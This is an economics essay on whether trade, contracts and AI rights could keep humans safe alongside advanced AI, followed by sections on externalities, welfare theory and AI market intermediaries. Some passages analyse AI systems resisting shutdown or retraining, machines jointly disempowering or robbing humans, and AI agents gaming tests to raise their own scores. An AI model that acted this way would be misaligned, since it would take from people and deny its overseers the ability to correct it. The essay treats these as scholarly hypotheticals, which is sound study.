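In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson asked his students what kind of robots they would like to live with. Most wanted weak robots that would stay below people in status and be stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. Experts at a workshop he attended around the same time were happy with very capable robots, but most thought it very important to give them the right values. Hanson thought both groups were worrying about the wrong thing.

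Hanson compared the choice to emigration. Someone forced to leave their country would look for a place where people valued their skills, sold what they wanted cheaply, and didn't threaten them with theft or violence. They wouldn't choose by surveying the inhabitants' values. So as long as robots are not vastly more capable than people, Hanson wanted them to be as able and law-abiding as possible, because that would make them good trading partners. Once robots are vastly more capable, people would be more like retirees choosing a country. Retirees have little work to sell and live on what they own, so they need neighbours who respect property. If robots kept the peace with people under the same law they used among themselves, he expected people to live comfortably on the edge of a very rich economy.

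Hanson developed the argument in *Seek Peace, Not Values* (2010), a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had written that people could not expect to survive in the long run alongside superior machines that were indifferent to them. Hanson answered that trade, contracts and treaties already keep the peace between people with very different values. He took seriously the fear that richer machines would outbid people for scarce things, such as houses with a sea view. But he argued that this competition is worse when both sides want the same things, so people might prefer machines whose tastes differ from theirs. As for survival, he thought modest savings now and secure property later would be enough to support many descendants.

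The reply about savings depends on prices. Food needs land and energy, which machines may also need, so its price could rise faster than savings grow. If savings grow by 5 per cent a year and the price of food by 10 per cent, unspent savings will buy about half as much food after 15 years. Savings might grow much faster in an economy full of productive machines. But the reply doesn't help people without savings, and a farm labourer on ₹300 a day can't save much.

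### A partner who wants your good

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, agreed with part of this. It makes no difference to most of us whether a stranger enjoys croquet. But people who want machines to share human values want machines that care whether people do well, not machines with human hobbies. Grace thought such a partner would, in principle, be far better than one that only trades. We gain a great deal from trading with the rest of the world, but we would gain much more if it wanted above all to please us.

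The difference between fair exchange and benevolence matters most to someone with nothing to sell. Markets weight people's wants by their wealth, so a partner who only trades has no reason to supply this person, while a benevolent partner does.

Grace still expected laws to get more attention than values, and thought this was right. We often can't predict how a more intelligent agent will pursue its goals, so it is hard to infer those goals from its behaviour. It is easier to check whether it has obeyed a simple rule. She pointed to companies, which are already more capable than any one person in some ways. An inspector can find out, with some trouble, whether a company gave its workers proper toilet breaks, but could hardly work out whether its policy on breaks was the best by some agreed set of values. Grace made an exception for a machine that very quickly became powerful enough to control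 everything, because then the values its makers gave it would matter most.

In a later piece she addressed the obvious objection, which she had once found convincing, that strong machines would stop obeying a law that protects weak people. The objection imagines one machine facing one person. The machine seems to gain by robbing the person whenever their property is worth more to it than the cost of taking it plus anything it could get by leaving them alone. In a society of many machines, though, the others have in effect agreed to side with the victim. A would-be robber has to persuade a majority, measured by power, to change sides at the same moment, and anyone it approaches may report it.

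Even a successful robbery sets a precedent that endangers the robbers. Suppose 100 equally powerful machines together rob all the humans. Everyone now knows that a majority can get away with it, so 51 of the machines might next rob the other 49. A machine that can't tell which side it will be on has nearly an even chance of losing everything.

This reasoning fails if the machines can be confident that they will stop after the first robbery. Slave-owning societies enforced contracts among free people for centuries without extending the same protection to slaves, and the free did not generally fear that they would be next. Grace saw that a clean line between humans and machines would give the machines an obvious place to stop, so she hoped for a wide range of machines and human–machine mixtures, with trade and friendship across the line and no separate laws for each side. Hanson also recommended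 that humans and machines live intermingled under the same institutions.

Grace also acknowledged that compassion might explain some of the protection that weak people now have. She suggested looking at groups whom most people wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. Her impression was that they fare badly but usually better than they would without law, though she said she had not studied this in depth.

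### Gains from trade and a living wage

Most people live mainly on what they earn, so it matters whether machines would still buy their work. Economists' standard reason for thinking they might is comparative advantage, the principle that a person can gain by trading even with a partner who is better at everything.

Suppose that in an hour a machine can bake 60 loaves or weave 60 metres of cloth, while Ben can bake 1 loaf or weave 3 metres. The machine gives up a loaf for every metre it weaves, while Ben gives up only a third of a loaf. Both therefore gain if Ben trades cloth for the machine's bread at any rate between a third of a loaf and a whole loaf per metre. At two thirds of a loaf per metre, Ben can weave for an hour and trade his 3 metres for 2 loaves, twice as many as he could have baked. The machine gives up 2 loaves for the cloth instead of the 3 it would have given up to weave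 it.

In a ten-hour day, Ben now earns 20 loaves instead of 10. If he needs 8 to live, he is comfortable. But the theory implies only that he does better by trading than by not trading, and he may end up with less than 8 either way.

Suppose the machine becomes ten times faster at weaving, so that a metre costs it only a tenth of a loaf. It has no reason to pay Ben more than that, so he can earn at most 0.3 loaves an hour, or 3 a day. He would earn more by baking, but if he rents his oven, the machine can outbid him for it, because it bakes 60 loaves an hour and he bakes 1. That leaves him with weaving. He still gains from trade, since 3 loaves are better than none, but he starves. Hanson noted that when cars replaced horses, most horses "could not afford subsistence wages". They could still pull carts, but that work was now worth less than their feed.

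Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that human work could keep its value long after machines surpass people at every task. They imagine an AI system whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible. If it is short of computer chips, it may use those it has to find primes and pay people to maintain its servers, since people don't need advanced chips to live. If it is short of energy, which people do need, it would do better to keep the energy and do the maintenance itself. Energy would then be like Ben's oven. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a very capable system might solve its energy shortage by building fusion reactors, leaving chips as the bottleneck. That could happen, but it is a lot to rely on.

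Explaining a job to people also takes effort. In the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Filan pointed out that a server room might be so intricate that telling a person which parts to sweep, and with which broom, would take more effort than sweeping it. Salib agreed that this can prevent trade, and that people can have a comparative advantage and still earn too little to live on.

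### Contracts as a way to avoid war

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose giving advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as companies already can. The purpose is to keep people safe, and the argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems have feelings. It concerns systems that plan ahead, have somewhat different goals from people and are roughly as powerful as people, within wide margins. Today such a system would be its maker's property. If it had the wrong goals, its maker would want to shut it down or retrain it, and the system would have reason to resist.

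Salib and Goldstein model this as a two-player game between humans and AIs. Each can attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or leave the other alone.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing otherwise. If humans leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. The AIs therefore do better by attacking whatever humans do, and the same is true for humans. So both attack and each gets 1,000, although each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs assume that a winner can take the loser's resources, that fighting destroys some of them, that attackers have the advantage, and that a war is most destructive when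 both sides attack.

A court can enforce a small contract between humans and AIs, such as a vaccine design in return for some computing time. In the model, each round of such trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 rounds each has gained 5,001, more than a successful attack would bring, so both would rather keep trading. A peace treaty would not help, because if one side broke it there might be no court left to sue in. A right not to be deleted is also unreliable, because humans would be tempted to withdraw a right that benefits AIs at their expense.

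That doesn't guarantee peace, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, getting 1,000 instead of nothing. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting AI systems rights while they are still weak would convince them that humans intend to cooperate.

The model also depends more on the future than they allow. They ignore discounting, which gives later gains less weight, and write that including it would generally just require more rounds. But suppose that after each round there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that trade ends for good. The players can then expect 1,000 rounds on average, worth 3,000 in total, and attacking for 5,000 looks better however patient they are. With these payoffs, the chance has to be below about 1 in 1,667 for peace to hold. The numbers are only illustrative, and larger gains from each round would make peace easier to sustain. Still, the AIs have to expect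 people to remain useful for a long time. Salib accepted in his interview with Filan that if both sides could foresee a date soon when trade would stop being worthwhile, they would expect a war then and have reason to start it now.

There is some evidence that trade makes peace more likely. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. But these results concern people with similar abilities, who will probably always have something to offer one another.

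Peace can also leave one side with very little. In another of their examples, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can therefore expect 40 per cent from fighting and should accept any peaceful division that gives it more. If we change the example so that the AIs have a 90 per cent chance of winning, they can expect 72 per cent from war and humans only 8. Humans should then accept a peace that leaves them with 9 per cent.

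### Losing everything lawfully

Critics of relying on the law reply that much stronger traders wouldn't need to break it. A trader far cleverer than any present-day firm, with no concern for people's welfare, could use manipulative advertising, small print and lobbying for favourable laws, as firms already do, much of it legally. The critics conclude that such traders could end up with most of what ordinary people own, and that people will be safe only if somebody builds machines to care about them.

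Ben could lose most of his wealth without any single deal looking outrageous. If he signs contracts that each leave him 1 per cent poorer, he has 37 per cent left after 100 contracts and 5 per cent after 300. On a purely procedural view of justice, he has no complaint as long as nobody forced or deceived him.

Ben does have some defences. Rival traders may offer him better terms, and courts refuse to enforce some unfair terms. He could also hire a program to read the small print. But to protect him from a trader that clever, the program would have to be nearly as clever and put his interests first, so somebody would still have to build a benevolent machine.

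The critics cite enclosure in England as a historical example. Between about 1760 and 1830, Parliament passed many acts that turned common land into private fields, and many villagers who had lived partly off the commons became landless labourers. Defenders of enclosure reply that it probably made farming more productive and that living standards later rose for every class. Both accounts can be true, because the people who lost the land were mostly not the people who enjoyed the later gains. Their descendants shared in those gains largely by selling their labour to factories, which people may not be able to do if machines do the work.

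### Who writes the rules

Landowners dominated the Parliament that enclosed the commons, and most villagers had no vote. Much of the dispute about machines likewise depends on who would make and enforce the law.

In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson recommended enforcing retirement and inheritance contracts so consistently that they become deeply embedded in the law. Later generations would then hesitate to break them for fear of undermining other contracts. He admitted that this might not always work, but thought it much easier than proving that machines, and everything they build, will always have good values.

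His plan assumes that machines will need contract law among themselves and won't be able to make an exception for people. But machines may not need an exception to harm people. A reader's comment beneath Hanson's post imagines 100 trillion machines voting to remove the oxygen from the air because it corrodes metal. People already alive would get a subsidy, but anyone born later would have to buy oxygen at the market price. The rule would apply to everyone, and ten billion people could not outvote the machines.

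Salib and Goldstein assume that people will write the rules first and keep the power to enforce them. Those rules could forbid AI systems to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve their own abilities without human oversight. Salib and Goldstein make no firm recommendation about giving AI systems the vote. They point out that foreign companies usually keep their property even in countries where they have no vote, because taxing them too heavily would end profitable trade. That incentive would protect people without political power only while they had something to sell. Salib and Goldstein accept that granting rights would not restrain a machine that gained nothing from trading with humanity and could defeat it with almost no loss to itself.

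The critics assume that people who can still vote would fail to stop the law from changing to their disadvantage, which is plausible if the machines are persuasive enough. Their own remedy, a benevolent machine, also requires a good deal of trust. Somebody has to know how to build one and want to, and everyone else would have to trust that the builders had done so, because, as Grace observed, outsiders can hardly check what a superior machine values. The builders might prefer a machine that cared mainly about them.

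## How a market can do harm while serving its customers

A machine that cared mainly about its builders could serve them well and harm everyone else. Ordinary firms similarly harm people who never buy from them, without ill will or superior ability. Economists call a cost or benefit an externality if it falls on people outside a trade and the price leaves it out. Firms can also harm their own customers by selling them things they want that are bad for them.

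### A dye works on a river

A dye works sells wool cloth for 60 coins a bolt, in a market so large that its output doesn't affect the price. The first bolt costs 21 coins to make, the second 22, and so on, because more output means overtime and older machines. The works makes 40 bolts, and the last only just covers its cost. But the waste from each bolt kills fish that people downstream would have caught and sold for a profit of 10 coins.

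| Bolts made | Profit of the works | Loss to the fishers | Profit minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 590 | 200 | 390 |
| 30 | 735 | 300 | 435 |
| 40 | 780 | 400 | 380 |

The best quantity is 30 bolts, if we count a coin the same whoever gets it. Each of the first 30 earns the works at least 10 coins, enough to cover the fishers' loss from dead fish. The next ten earn it only 45 coins in total and cost the fishers 100. Closing the works would save all the fish, but by this measure it would be worse than leaving it alone.

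The outcome with 40 bolts isn't Pareto efficient either. If the fishers paid the works 70 coins to make ten fewer bolts, both sides would gain. The first welfare theorem doesn't apply because nobody trades clean water, which affects the fishers' income.

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the economist A. C. Pigou suggested taxing activities that harm third parties. A tax of 10 coins a bolt raises the cost of the thirty-first bolt from 51 coins to 61, so the works stops at 30 bolts. The government collects 300 coins, which happens to equal the fishers' remaining loss. The tax corrects the output whether or not the fishers receive any of this money, so the outcome can be efficient and still leave them poorer than before the works opened.

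The government also has to know roughly how much damage each bolt does. If it overestimates and sets the tax at 25 coins, the works makes only 15 bolts. Profit minus loss is then 330 coins, less than the 380 with no tax.

### Bargaining over the river

Ronald Coase questioned Pigou's approach in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). He pointed out that the harm runs in both directions, since protecting the fishers harms the works. He also argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the two sides would reach the efficient output by themselves, as long as the law made clear who had which rights.

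If the works has a right to discharge its waste, the fishers will offer it between 45 and 100 coins to give up the last ten bolts. If the fishers have a right to clean water, the works will buy permission to make 30 bolts for between 300 and 735 coins. The works makes 30 bolts in both cases, but the fishers pay in the first and receive money in the second, so the legal right acts like any other endowment.

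Coase called the assumption of costless bargaining very unrealistic, and much of his article is about what the law should do when bargaining is expensive. Some people still cite him as if he had shown that governments needn't act on pollution. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* lists the main costs of bargaining as finding the people affected, negotiating with them and enforcing the deal. On the river, the total gain from a deal is 55 coins. If there are 100 fishers and it takes a coin's worth of time to find and persuade each one, arranging the deal costs 100 coins, which is more than it gains.

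Cosmos Institute blames these costs for societies' reliance on central planners, whose rules it considers clumsy and easy for special interests to capture. If software lowered the costs, people could settle more disputes by bargaining. Perrier cites recent economic work which found that AI could make it cheaper to enforce contracts and find out what people want, but that this wouldn't guarantee better outcomes.

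One reason is that each fisher would like the others to pay. When the works makes ten fewer bolts, each of the 100 fishers gains 1 coin, including those who contributed nothing. Cleaner water is a public good, meaning that one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can exclude those who don't pay. If an organiser asks each fisher for 0.7 coins, each does better by refusing, whatever the others do, unless the deal depends on that one contribution. If they all refuse, none of them gains the coin. Street lighting and flood defences have the same problem, so governments usually pay for them out of taxes. A government can make everyone contribute, but it still has to find out how much the good is worth to them.

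### Those who cannot bid

Even free bargaining wouldn't help people who haven't been born. If the dye ruins the river for a century, most of the people it harms can't make the works an offer today.

Owners sometimes protect future people's interests for their own profit. Someone who owns a forest can sell it to a younger buyer, who will pay more if the trees are healthy, so the owner has a reason to look after them. But nobody owns the atmosphere, and even owners discount the distant future. At 5 per cent interest, 1,000 coins in a hundred years are worth about 7.60 coins today, so an owner who cares only about money won't spend 10 coins now to prevent a loss of 1,000 then.

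A defender of discounting can reply that 10 coins invested at 5 per cent would grow to about 1,315 in a century, more than enough to compensate the victims. But the victims are compensated only if somebody invests the money and leaves it to them, and the market gives the owner no reason to do that rather than spend it on himself.

Animals have a further disadvantage, because markets treat them as goods. The table above includes dead fish only as lost income for the people who would have killed them. The suffering of a caged hen affects the price of eggs only if buyers care about it. Some do, and pay extra for eggs from hens with more space. But better treatment is a public good for everyone who cares about hens, so many of them leave others to pay for it.

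An economy that keeps hens in cages could be Pareto efficient even if the definition counted hens as much as people, just as an economy with slavery can be. Giving a hen more room usually makes a farmer or a buyer worse off, and the hen cannot compensate them. To conclude that the cages are wrong, we have to weigh the hen's suffering against the price of eggs, as a benevolent mechanism would.

### Why small taxes can nearly always help

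Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, argued that inefficiency is normal in an economy and not confined to exceptions like pollution. In their account, it arises wherever people lack information or can't trade some of the things they care about, which they took to cover "for practical purposes, all economies".

In a perfect market, the side effects of price changes cancel out. When Carl's arrival raised the price of bread, each extra coin a buyer paid went to a seller, which redistributed money but wasted nothing. Greenwald and Stiglitz showed that the effects don't cancel out if people's choices also change something else that matters, such as the average quality of goods that buyers can't inspect or the average care taken by drivers whom insurers can't watch.

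One of their examples is a tax on alcohol. To put numbers on it, suppose a drink costs 5 coins to make and sells for 5. Each drink adds 1 coin to expected accident claims, which insurers recover by raising everyone's premiums. Ann buys a drink that is worth 5.10 coins to her, although its full cost is 6. A tax of 0.20 coins would raise the price to 5.20, so she wouldn't buy it. She would be 0.10 coins worse off, and drivers as a group would save 1 coin.

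A small tax deters only the drinks that were barely worth buying, so drinkers lose almost nothing and claims fall a good deal. A higher tax also deters drinks that people value more, and in this example the best tax is 1 coin. If insurers could see how much each customer drank, they would charge for it directly and the tax would be unnecessary.

Greenwald and Stiglitz generalise this with a test. They start from an equilibrium without taxes and let the government introduce a small one, while using transfers to keep every household exactly as well off as before. If the government has money left over, it could have made everyone better off, so the original equilibrium wasn't efficient even given what people were able to know. The money left over, R, changes with the tax t at the rate

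dR/dt = Π − B.

Here Π is the change in firms' profits caused by changes in variables like average quality or care, and B is the change those same variables cause in what households must spend to stay as well off. The effects of prices themselves cancel out. If a tax changes any of these variables, Π − B is zero only by coincidence. If Π − B isn't zero, either a small tax or a small subsidy will help.

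The result shows that improvements exist, but not that they are large or that a government will find them. Greenwald and Stiglitz leave politics aside, and they recognise that a government may not know whom to compensate. If it can't tell which type of consumer each person is, it can generally still make everyone better off through taxes on goods alone, but only if there are more taxable goods than types of consumer. It would also have to know a lot about how each type responds. So the theorem removes the presumption that an unregulated market is efficient, but it doesn't create a presumption in favour of any particular tax.

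### Programs that shop for people

Some economists have begun to ask how these results change when AI systems make many of the decisions. In a separate paper on the first welfare theorem, Perrier lets an AI system be a tool, a delegate that chooses for somebody else, an agent whose own welfare counts because it directs itself, or a being whose welfare counts on other grounds, such as sentience. Someone has to assign these roles before trade begins, because an outcome that is efficient when only humans count may be inefficient when some machines count too.

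The paper proves that equilibrium is still efficient under conditions much like those Perrier gives for the second theorem. The proof also requires that any program that shops for someone ends up choosing what is best for that person, either because it shares the person's aims or because a check such as an audit or a liability rule corrects it. These conditions assume away most of what could go wrong, so the theorem is more useful as a checklist than as a reassurance.

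Suppose Ann and Ben each start with 6 units of bread and 6 of wool, and Ben lets a program shop for him using a mistaken estimate that he likes bread as much as Ann does. The price of a unit of bread rises to 2 units of wool and nobody trades, just as when a program persuaded Ben himself that he liked bread that much. The market clears, but Ben's real tastes haven't changed, so he and Ann would both be better off if he gave her 2 units of bread for 2 of wool.

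Perrier also gives a limit on how much welfare an owner can lose through a mistaken delegate at given prices. If the delegate's score for a bundle is never more than 0.1 away from the owner's true welfare, measured on the same scale, the bundle it chooses can be at most 0.2 worse than the best one. In the worst case, it overrates its choice by 0.1 and underrates the best bundle by 0.1. The limit is useful only if someone can measure the owner's true welfare, which is hard.

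In another of the paper's examples, AI makes fake certificates so convincing that buyers can't tell real goods from fraudulent ones. Both then sell at a single price, and sellers of real goods lose out. Perrier argues that AI makes this old kind of fraud more common and larger in scale.

### When a program has its own aims

A delegate may also understand what its owner wants and pursue something else. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which firms give computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent cares about the firm's profit but also about a score of its own. It can divert capacity from useful work to raise this score, for example by passing a test without solving the problem the test was meant to check. The owner knows this but can't control how the agent uses the capacity.

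Prices give the agents some reason not to divert computing capacity. If all of them divert more, less is left for useful work, so firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages and scarcer computing make each remaining unit of useful computing more profitable, and the agents care partly about profit. An agent that cares only a little about its score may divert nothing at all, even though its aims differ from its owner's.

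But diversion also raises the probability of a disaster that destroys part of everyone's income. Pinter assumes that the disaster reduces profits but not the agents' scores. As the disaster becomes more likely, useful work loses value compared with the score, so the agents divert more. If the disaster reduced the scores in the same proportion as profits, this feedback would disappear.

The two forces can produce more than one equilibrium. In one example, the agents may divert about 3 per cent of capacity or about 87 per cent, with the same technology and aims in both cases. By Pinter's formula, the chance of disaster is about 14 per cent in the first case and nearly 99 per cent in the second. The agents' expectations are correct in both. The example assumes that a disaster destroys 99 per cent of output, so it shows what the model allows and is not a forecast.

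Firms can also install too much AI capacity, because each owner takes the risk of disaster as given, although all the owners together increase it. In another of Pinter's examples, owners install 1 unit of capacity, but society would do best with about 0.86. Pinter proves that a small cut by all firms together helps whenever agents divert some capacity and the feedback from risk isn't too strong.

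With two industries, the conclusion can be reversed. Suppose one makes software, the other makes devices, and consumers need both. More AI capacity in the device industry makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. This draws the software agents back to useful work, so total diversion can fall. In Pinter's numerical example, a small charge on capacity raises welfare in one industry but lowers it in the other, and charging both still does some good. The charge is on capacity because nobody can observe diversion well enough to tax it, which makes it less precise than Pigou's tax on each bolt of cloth.

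Checking the agents' work has mixed effects too. If every firm spends more on checks, useful output and wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and undoes some of the benefit. In the model with one industry, moving a little money from new capacity to checks still raises welfare.

Pinter asked four AI models, three times each, for plausible values. Their central answers implied a single equilibrium with fairly little diversion. This is weak evidence, because the models have no special knowledge of the probability of a disaster that has never happened. The theory is more informative, because it gives a reason why competition might restrain misaligned systems and shows that this restraint may weaken when the danger is greatest.

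### What people choose and what is good for them

All these calculations treat what people want as the measure of what benefits them. This is usually reasonable for a loaf of bread. But suppose Ben pays 20 coins for a tonic that he believes will cure his illness. He would have paid up to 30, and the tonic cost 10 to make. A laboratory market would record a surplus of 20 coins. If the tonic is useless, Ben has lost 20 coins and the seller has gained 10, so the trade has made them 10 coins worse off in total.

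Better information would solve Ben's problem. It helps less with addiction, because a smoker may know the risks, want to stop, and still buy cigarettes every day. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar complaint about social media in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025). A person's choices can reflect values, social pressure, impulse or compulsion, and a record of the choices doesn't show which. A firm that has learned to keep people scrolling can point to the hours they spend as proof that they like its product.

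People can even keep buying something they wish didn't exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues offered American students money to deactivate their TikTok accounts for four weeks. On average, the students wanted about $59 to leave while others stayed, but they would have paid about $28 for everyone at their university to leave, themselves included. Staying was a sensible choice for each student, since being the only one to leave is unpleasant. The usual measure of consumer benefit would count the $59 as evidence that TikTok made them better off.

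Hardship can also lower what people ask for. Amartya Sen has argued that people deprived for a long time often learn to want only what they can get, because hoping for more would be painful. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) he describes a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Of the widowers, 48.5 per cent said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of the widows, although widows in that society were generally among the most deprived. A market that gave such a woman everything she asked for might give her very little, even if she had money.

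These examples don't show that officials would choose better. Someone who dismisses poor people's preferences as the product of hardship can use that reasoning to justify almost any interference in their lives. Officials can often offer them better options instead and see whether their choices change.

Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson argue in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (2009) that preferences are good evidence of welfare when people are mainly concerned with their own benefit and judge it well. An economist can then use people's choices to assess their welfare without a theory of what a good life consists of. But Hausman and McPherson deny that getting what you prefer is the same as being well off, because people make mistakes and also want things that have nothing to do with their own good, as when someone gives money to strangers.

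This seems to be the best available defence of the ordinary practice. It supports relying on purchases of bread, wool and drinking water, but gives much less support for relying on purchases of tonics, cigarettes and apps designed to hold attention. However, deciding when people judge well requires some view of what is good for them, as Edelman and colleagues point out about similar proposals. That view can often be modest, since we don't need a complete theory of welfare to know that Ben wanted a cure and didn't get one.

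### Opportunity instead of welfare

In *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004), the economist Robert Sugden argues that a person benefits from having more opportunities to get whatever they might want, whether or not their wants are consistent or wise. This lets him avoid the question of what is good for people. Suppose Ben wants tea on some days and coffee on others, for no reason he can give. To measure his welfare, an economist would have to decide which preference is the real one, but a shopkeeper can serve him by stocking both.

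Sugden showed that a competitive market does well by this standard. Roughly, the market gives people the opportunity to make any trade that is possible with the goods they have and that each of them might be willing to make. The result resembles the first welfare theorem but doesn't assume that people have stable preferences. It holds because traders look for unmet wants and can profit by satisfying them, even when those wants change from day to day.

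This defence of markets appeals to people who dislike being told what is good for them. But opportunities still depend on what a person owns, so the labourer in Maharashtra has few even when every shop is open to her. The defence also does not address externalities, because the fishers never had an opportunity to refuse the dye.

Addiction is a harder case, because a smoker who crosses the street to avoid a tobacconist would rather have one fewer opportunity to buy tobacco. Sugden thinks economists exaggerate how often people want to restrict their future choices, and that a responsible person can regard their later decisions as their own, even if they now hope to decide differently. This describes many people who eat dessert better than it describes people addicted to heroin. In any case, Sugden's argument doesn't try to show that markets make people's lives go well, so anyone judging whether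 a market is benevolent still has to consider welfare.

### Paying sellers for the good they do

*Market Intermediaries*, a recent proposal from the Meaning Alignment Institute, would have AI systems buy on behalf of large groups of people and pay sellers according to how much those people benefit. A company that makes an AI assistant would earn more when its users' lives went better, and nothing extra for keeping them online.

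The proposal uses car repair as an example. The intermediary first asks drivers what they want, such as a car that lasts or one that looks good. It groups drivers with similar needs so that they can bargain together, and invites garages to bid. A confident garage might ask for a high payment if the car lasts six months and a low one if it breaks down sooner, while a cautious garage might prefer a smaller gap between the two. The intermediary chooses garages based on their bids and past results, then lends them money while everyone waits to see whether the cars keep running.

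Contracts like this already exist. Airlines pay some maintenance firms for the hours an aircraft can fly, and some health insurers pay hospitals according to their patients' health. The Meaning Alignment Institute argues that such contracts are rare because they require an outcome that is easy to measure, inexpensive verification, and buyers who know about as much as sellers. It expects AI to help with all three, for instance by interviewing thousands of people about what they got from a service.

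Buyers would probably benefit from acting as a group. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) suggests that if a few AI companies came to dominate their market, only users with enough market power to set their own terms could pay by results. An intermediary could give ordinary users some of that power. But the paper also describes a trade-off the intermediary would face. When a user can't see whether an AI service has given a task to a strong model or a cheap one, payment by results can encourage the service to use the strong one. The user can improve this incentive by evaluating the results more accurately, but that costs more.

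Checking whether a car starts is much easier than measuring whether someone's life has gone better. The Meaning Alignment Institute proposes that people keep a record of what they find meaningful, which of these needs are unmet, and what has helped. Edelman and colleagues, some of whom work at the institute, describe collecting such values through interviews with a language model. To get past slogans, people describe what they pay attention to when they make a difficult choice. In a trial about how ChatGPT should answer sensitive questions, 89 per cent of a representative sample of Americans agreed that the process and result were fair. That is encouraging evidence about how to write rules for a chatbot, but it doesn't show that the interviews can measure how much good a product has done, which the paper lists among its open questions.

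Sellers have a reason to manipulate any measure that determines their pay. Suppose the organiser of an evening out receives $40 for each guest who reports that it was meaningful, and half of them do. Planning a better evening would cost $10 a guest and raise the share to 70 per cent, bringing in only $8 more per guest. Giving each guest a $5 present would raise it to 80 per cent and bring in $12 more, so the organiser will buy presents. The Meaning Alignment Institute foresees this problem, giving the example of garages that bribe customers for false reviews, but an organiser who wins good reports through charm alone would be harder to catch.

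Sellers can also earn more by choosing their customers. A reader of the proposal observed that a gym doesn't control whether its members turn up or how they live outside it. If an intermediary paid the gym by its members' health, the gym would earn most by recruiting people who were already fit. Paying for improvement would be better, but then somebody has to estimate how healthy the members would have been without the gym. And if payment depends on what people report, sellers will earn little by helping those who, like the widows near Calcutta, don't report anything wrong.

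The intermediary could have bad incentives of its own. The institute would make intermediaries audited nonprofits that publish their methods and compete for users. Audits would help, but competition would help less, because people who can't tell which products are good for them may also struggle to tell which intermediary is, and could end up with the one that flatters them most.

The institute planned to test the idea on social events. According to *LLM Market Intermediaries*, its $190,000 funding request, 200 participants would tell a language model about their unmet social needs, and an intermediary would spend $100 on activities for each participant. Organisers would receive the money only if participants reported a meaningful and positive experience. A control group would spend "their own funds in the regular market". In August 2025, Meaning Alignment Institute's *Looking for testers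 for a Social App* was still inviting people to try an early version of an app for this research.

As described, the comparison would favour the intermediary. If the control group doesn't also receive $100, the participants may be happier because someone else paid for their evening. Whether the organiser got paid would also depend on their reports, so they might be generous to someone they had just met. A fairer trial would give both groups the same money and survey everyone some weeks later about their social lives, with nobody's payment depending on the answers. The survey could also include the neighbours, to check whether the events had kept them awake.

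## Self-interest, kindness and mutual benefit as motives in trade

An organiser who is paid $40 for each contented guest earns the same whether motivated by care for the guests or only by the money. Some writers think trade works without any kindness between traders. Others think an honest deal already involves a limited form of kindness, or worry that markets drive kindness out.

### A mechanic finds a loose hose

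Suppose Ben takes a car that won't start to a garage, and the mechanic finds a loose hose. He could tighten it and charge 5 coins. He could instead tell Ben that the fuel pump has failed and sell him a new one for 100 coins, which costs the garage 60. Ben knows nothing about engines and would believe him.

The textbook model of a market assumes that people act only from self-interest, like the butcher in Adam Smith's sentence. Suppose a purely self-interested mechanic would make 35 coins more by lying, but would lose 300 coins of future profit if Ben found out. If the chance of that is 1 in 10, the lie costs him 30 coins on average, so he lies. If it is 1 in 5, the lie costs him 60, so he tells the truth.

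When he lies, he cheats Ben and also wastes a pump. Satz (2019), in *Do Markets Drive Out Traditional Values?*, argues that such problems are common because no contract can cover everything that matters. For example, an employer can't specify exactly how hard a worker should try. If workers slack whenever they can get away with it, employers have to pay for supervision that honest workers wouldn't need. So a market doesn't need kind traders, but it works badly if all traders are as unscrupulous as the textbook model allows. On this account, any good that traders do for one another is a by-product, and we could call a market benevolent only because of its results.

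In *Fraternity* (2008), the economists Luigino Bruni and Robert Sugden reject Gauthier's idea of the market as a morally free zone and describe a different motive. They take it from Antonio Genovesi, an economist in eighteenth-century Naples who saw trade as a form of mutual assistance. Bruni and Sugden argue that a buyer and a seller can each intend that both of them gain from the deal, just as two people carrying a table each intend that together they will get it into the next room. A mechanic with this intention tightens the hose and charges 5 coins, even if Ben would never discover a lie. The mechanic isn't making a sacrifice, because he expects to gain too.

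This is a good description of how many decent tradespeople see their work, and it explains their honesty without assuming they are selfless. Bruni and Sugden show that traders can have this motive, but not how many do. But a mechanic who wanted only mutual benefit would send Ben away if he didn't have 5 coins, because no deal could then benefit them both, while a benevolent mechanic might tighten the hose for free. So a market full of Bruni and Sugden's traders would be friendlier and more honest than the textbook one without being benevolent.

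### Caring about the person you serve

The philosopher Barry Maguire doubts that traders can care about one another even to this extent if they act on the usual defence of markets. In *Efficient Markets and Alienation*, Maguire (2022) considers managers who pursue their firm's profit, within the law and without deceiving anyone, because they believe that everyone benefits from an efficient market. Joseph Heath has defended rules for managers on roughly these grounds. Maguire argues that such managers are alienated from the people they serve and employ, meaning that the way they have organised their work prevents them from showing care for one another. He assumes that to care about someone is to be moved by their needs for their own sake.

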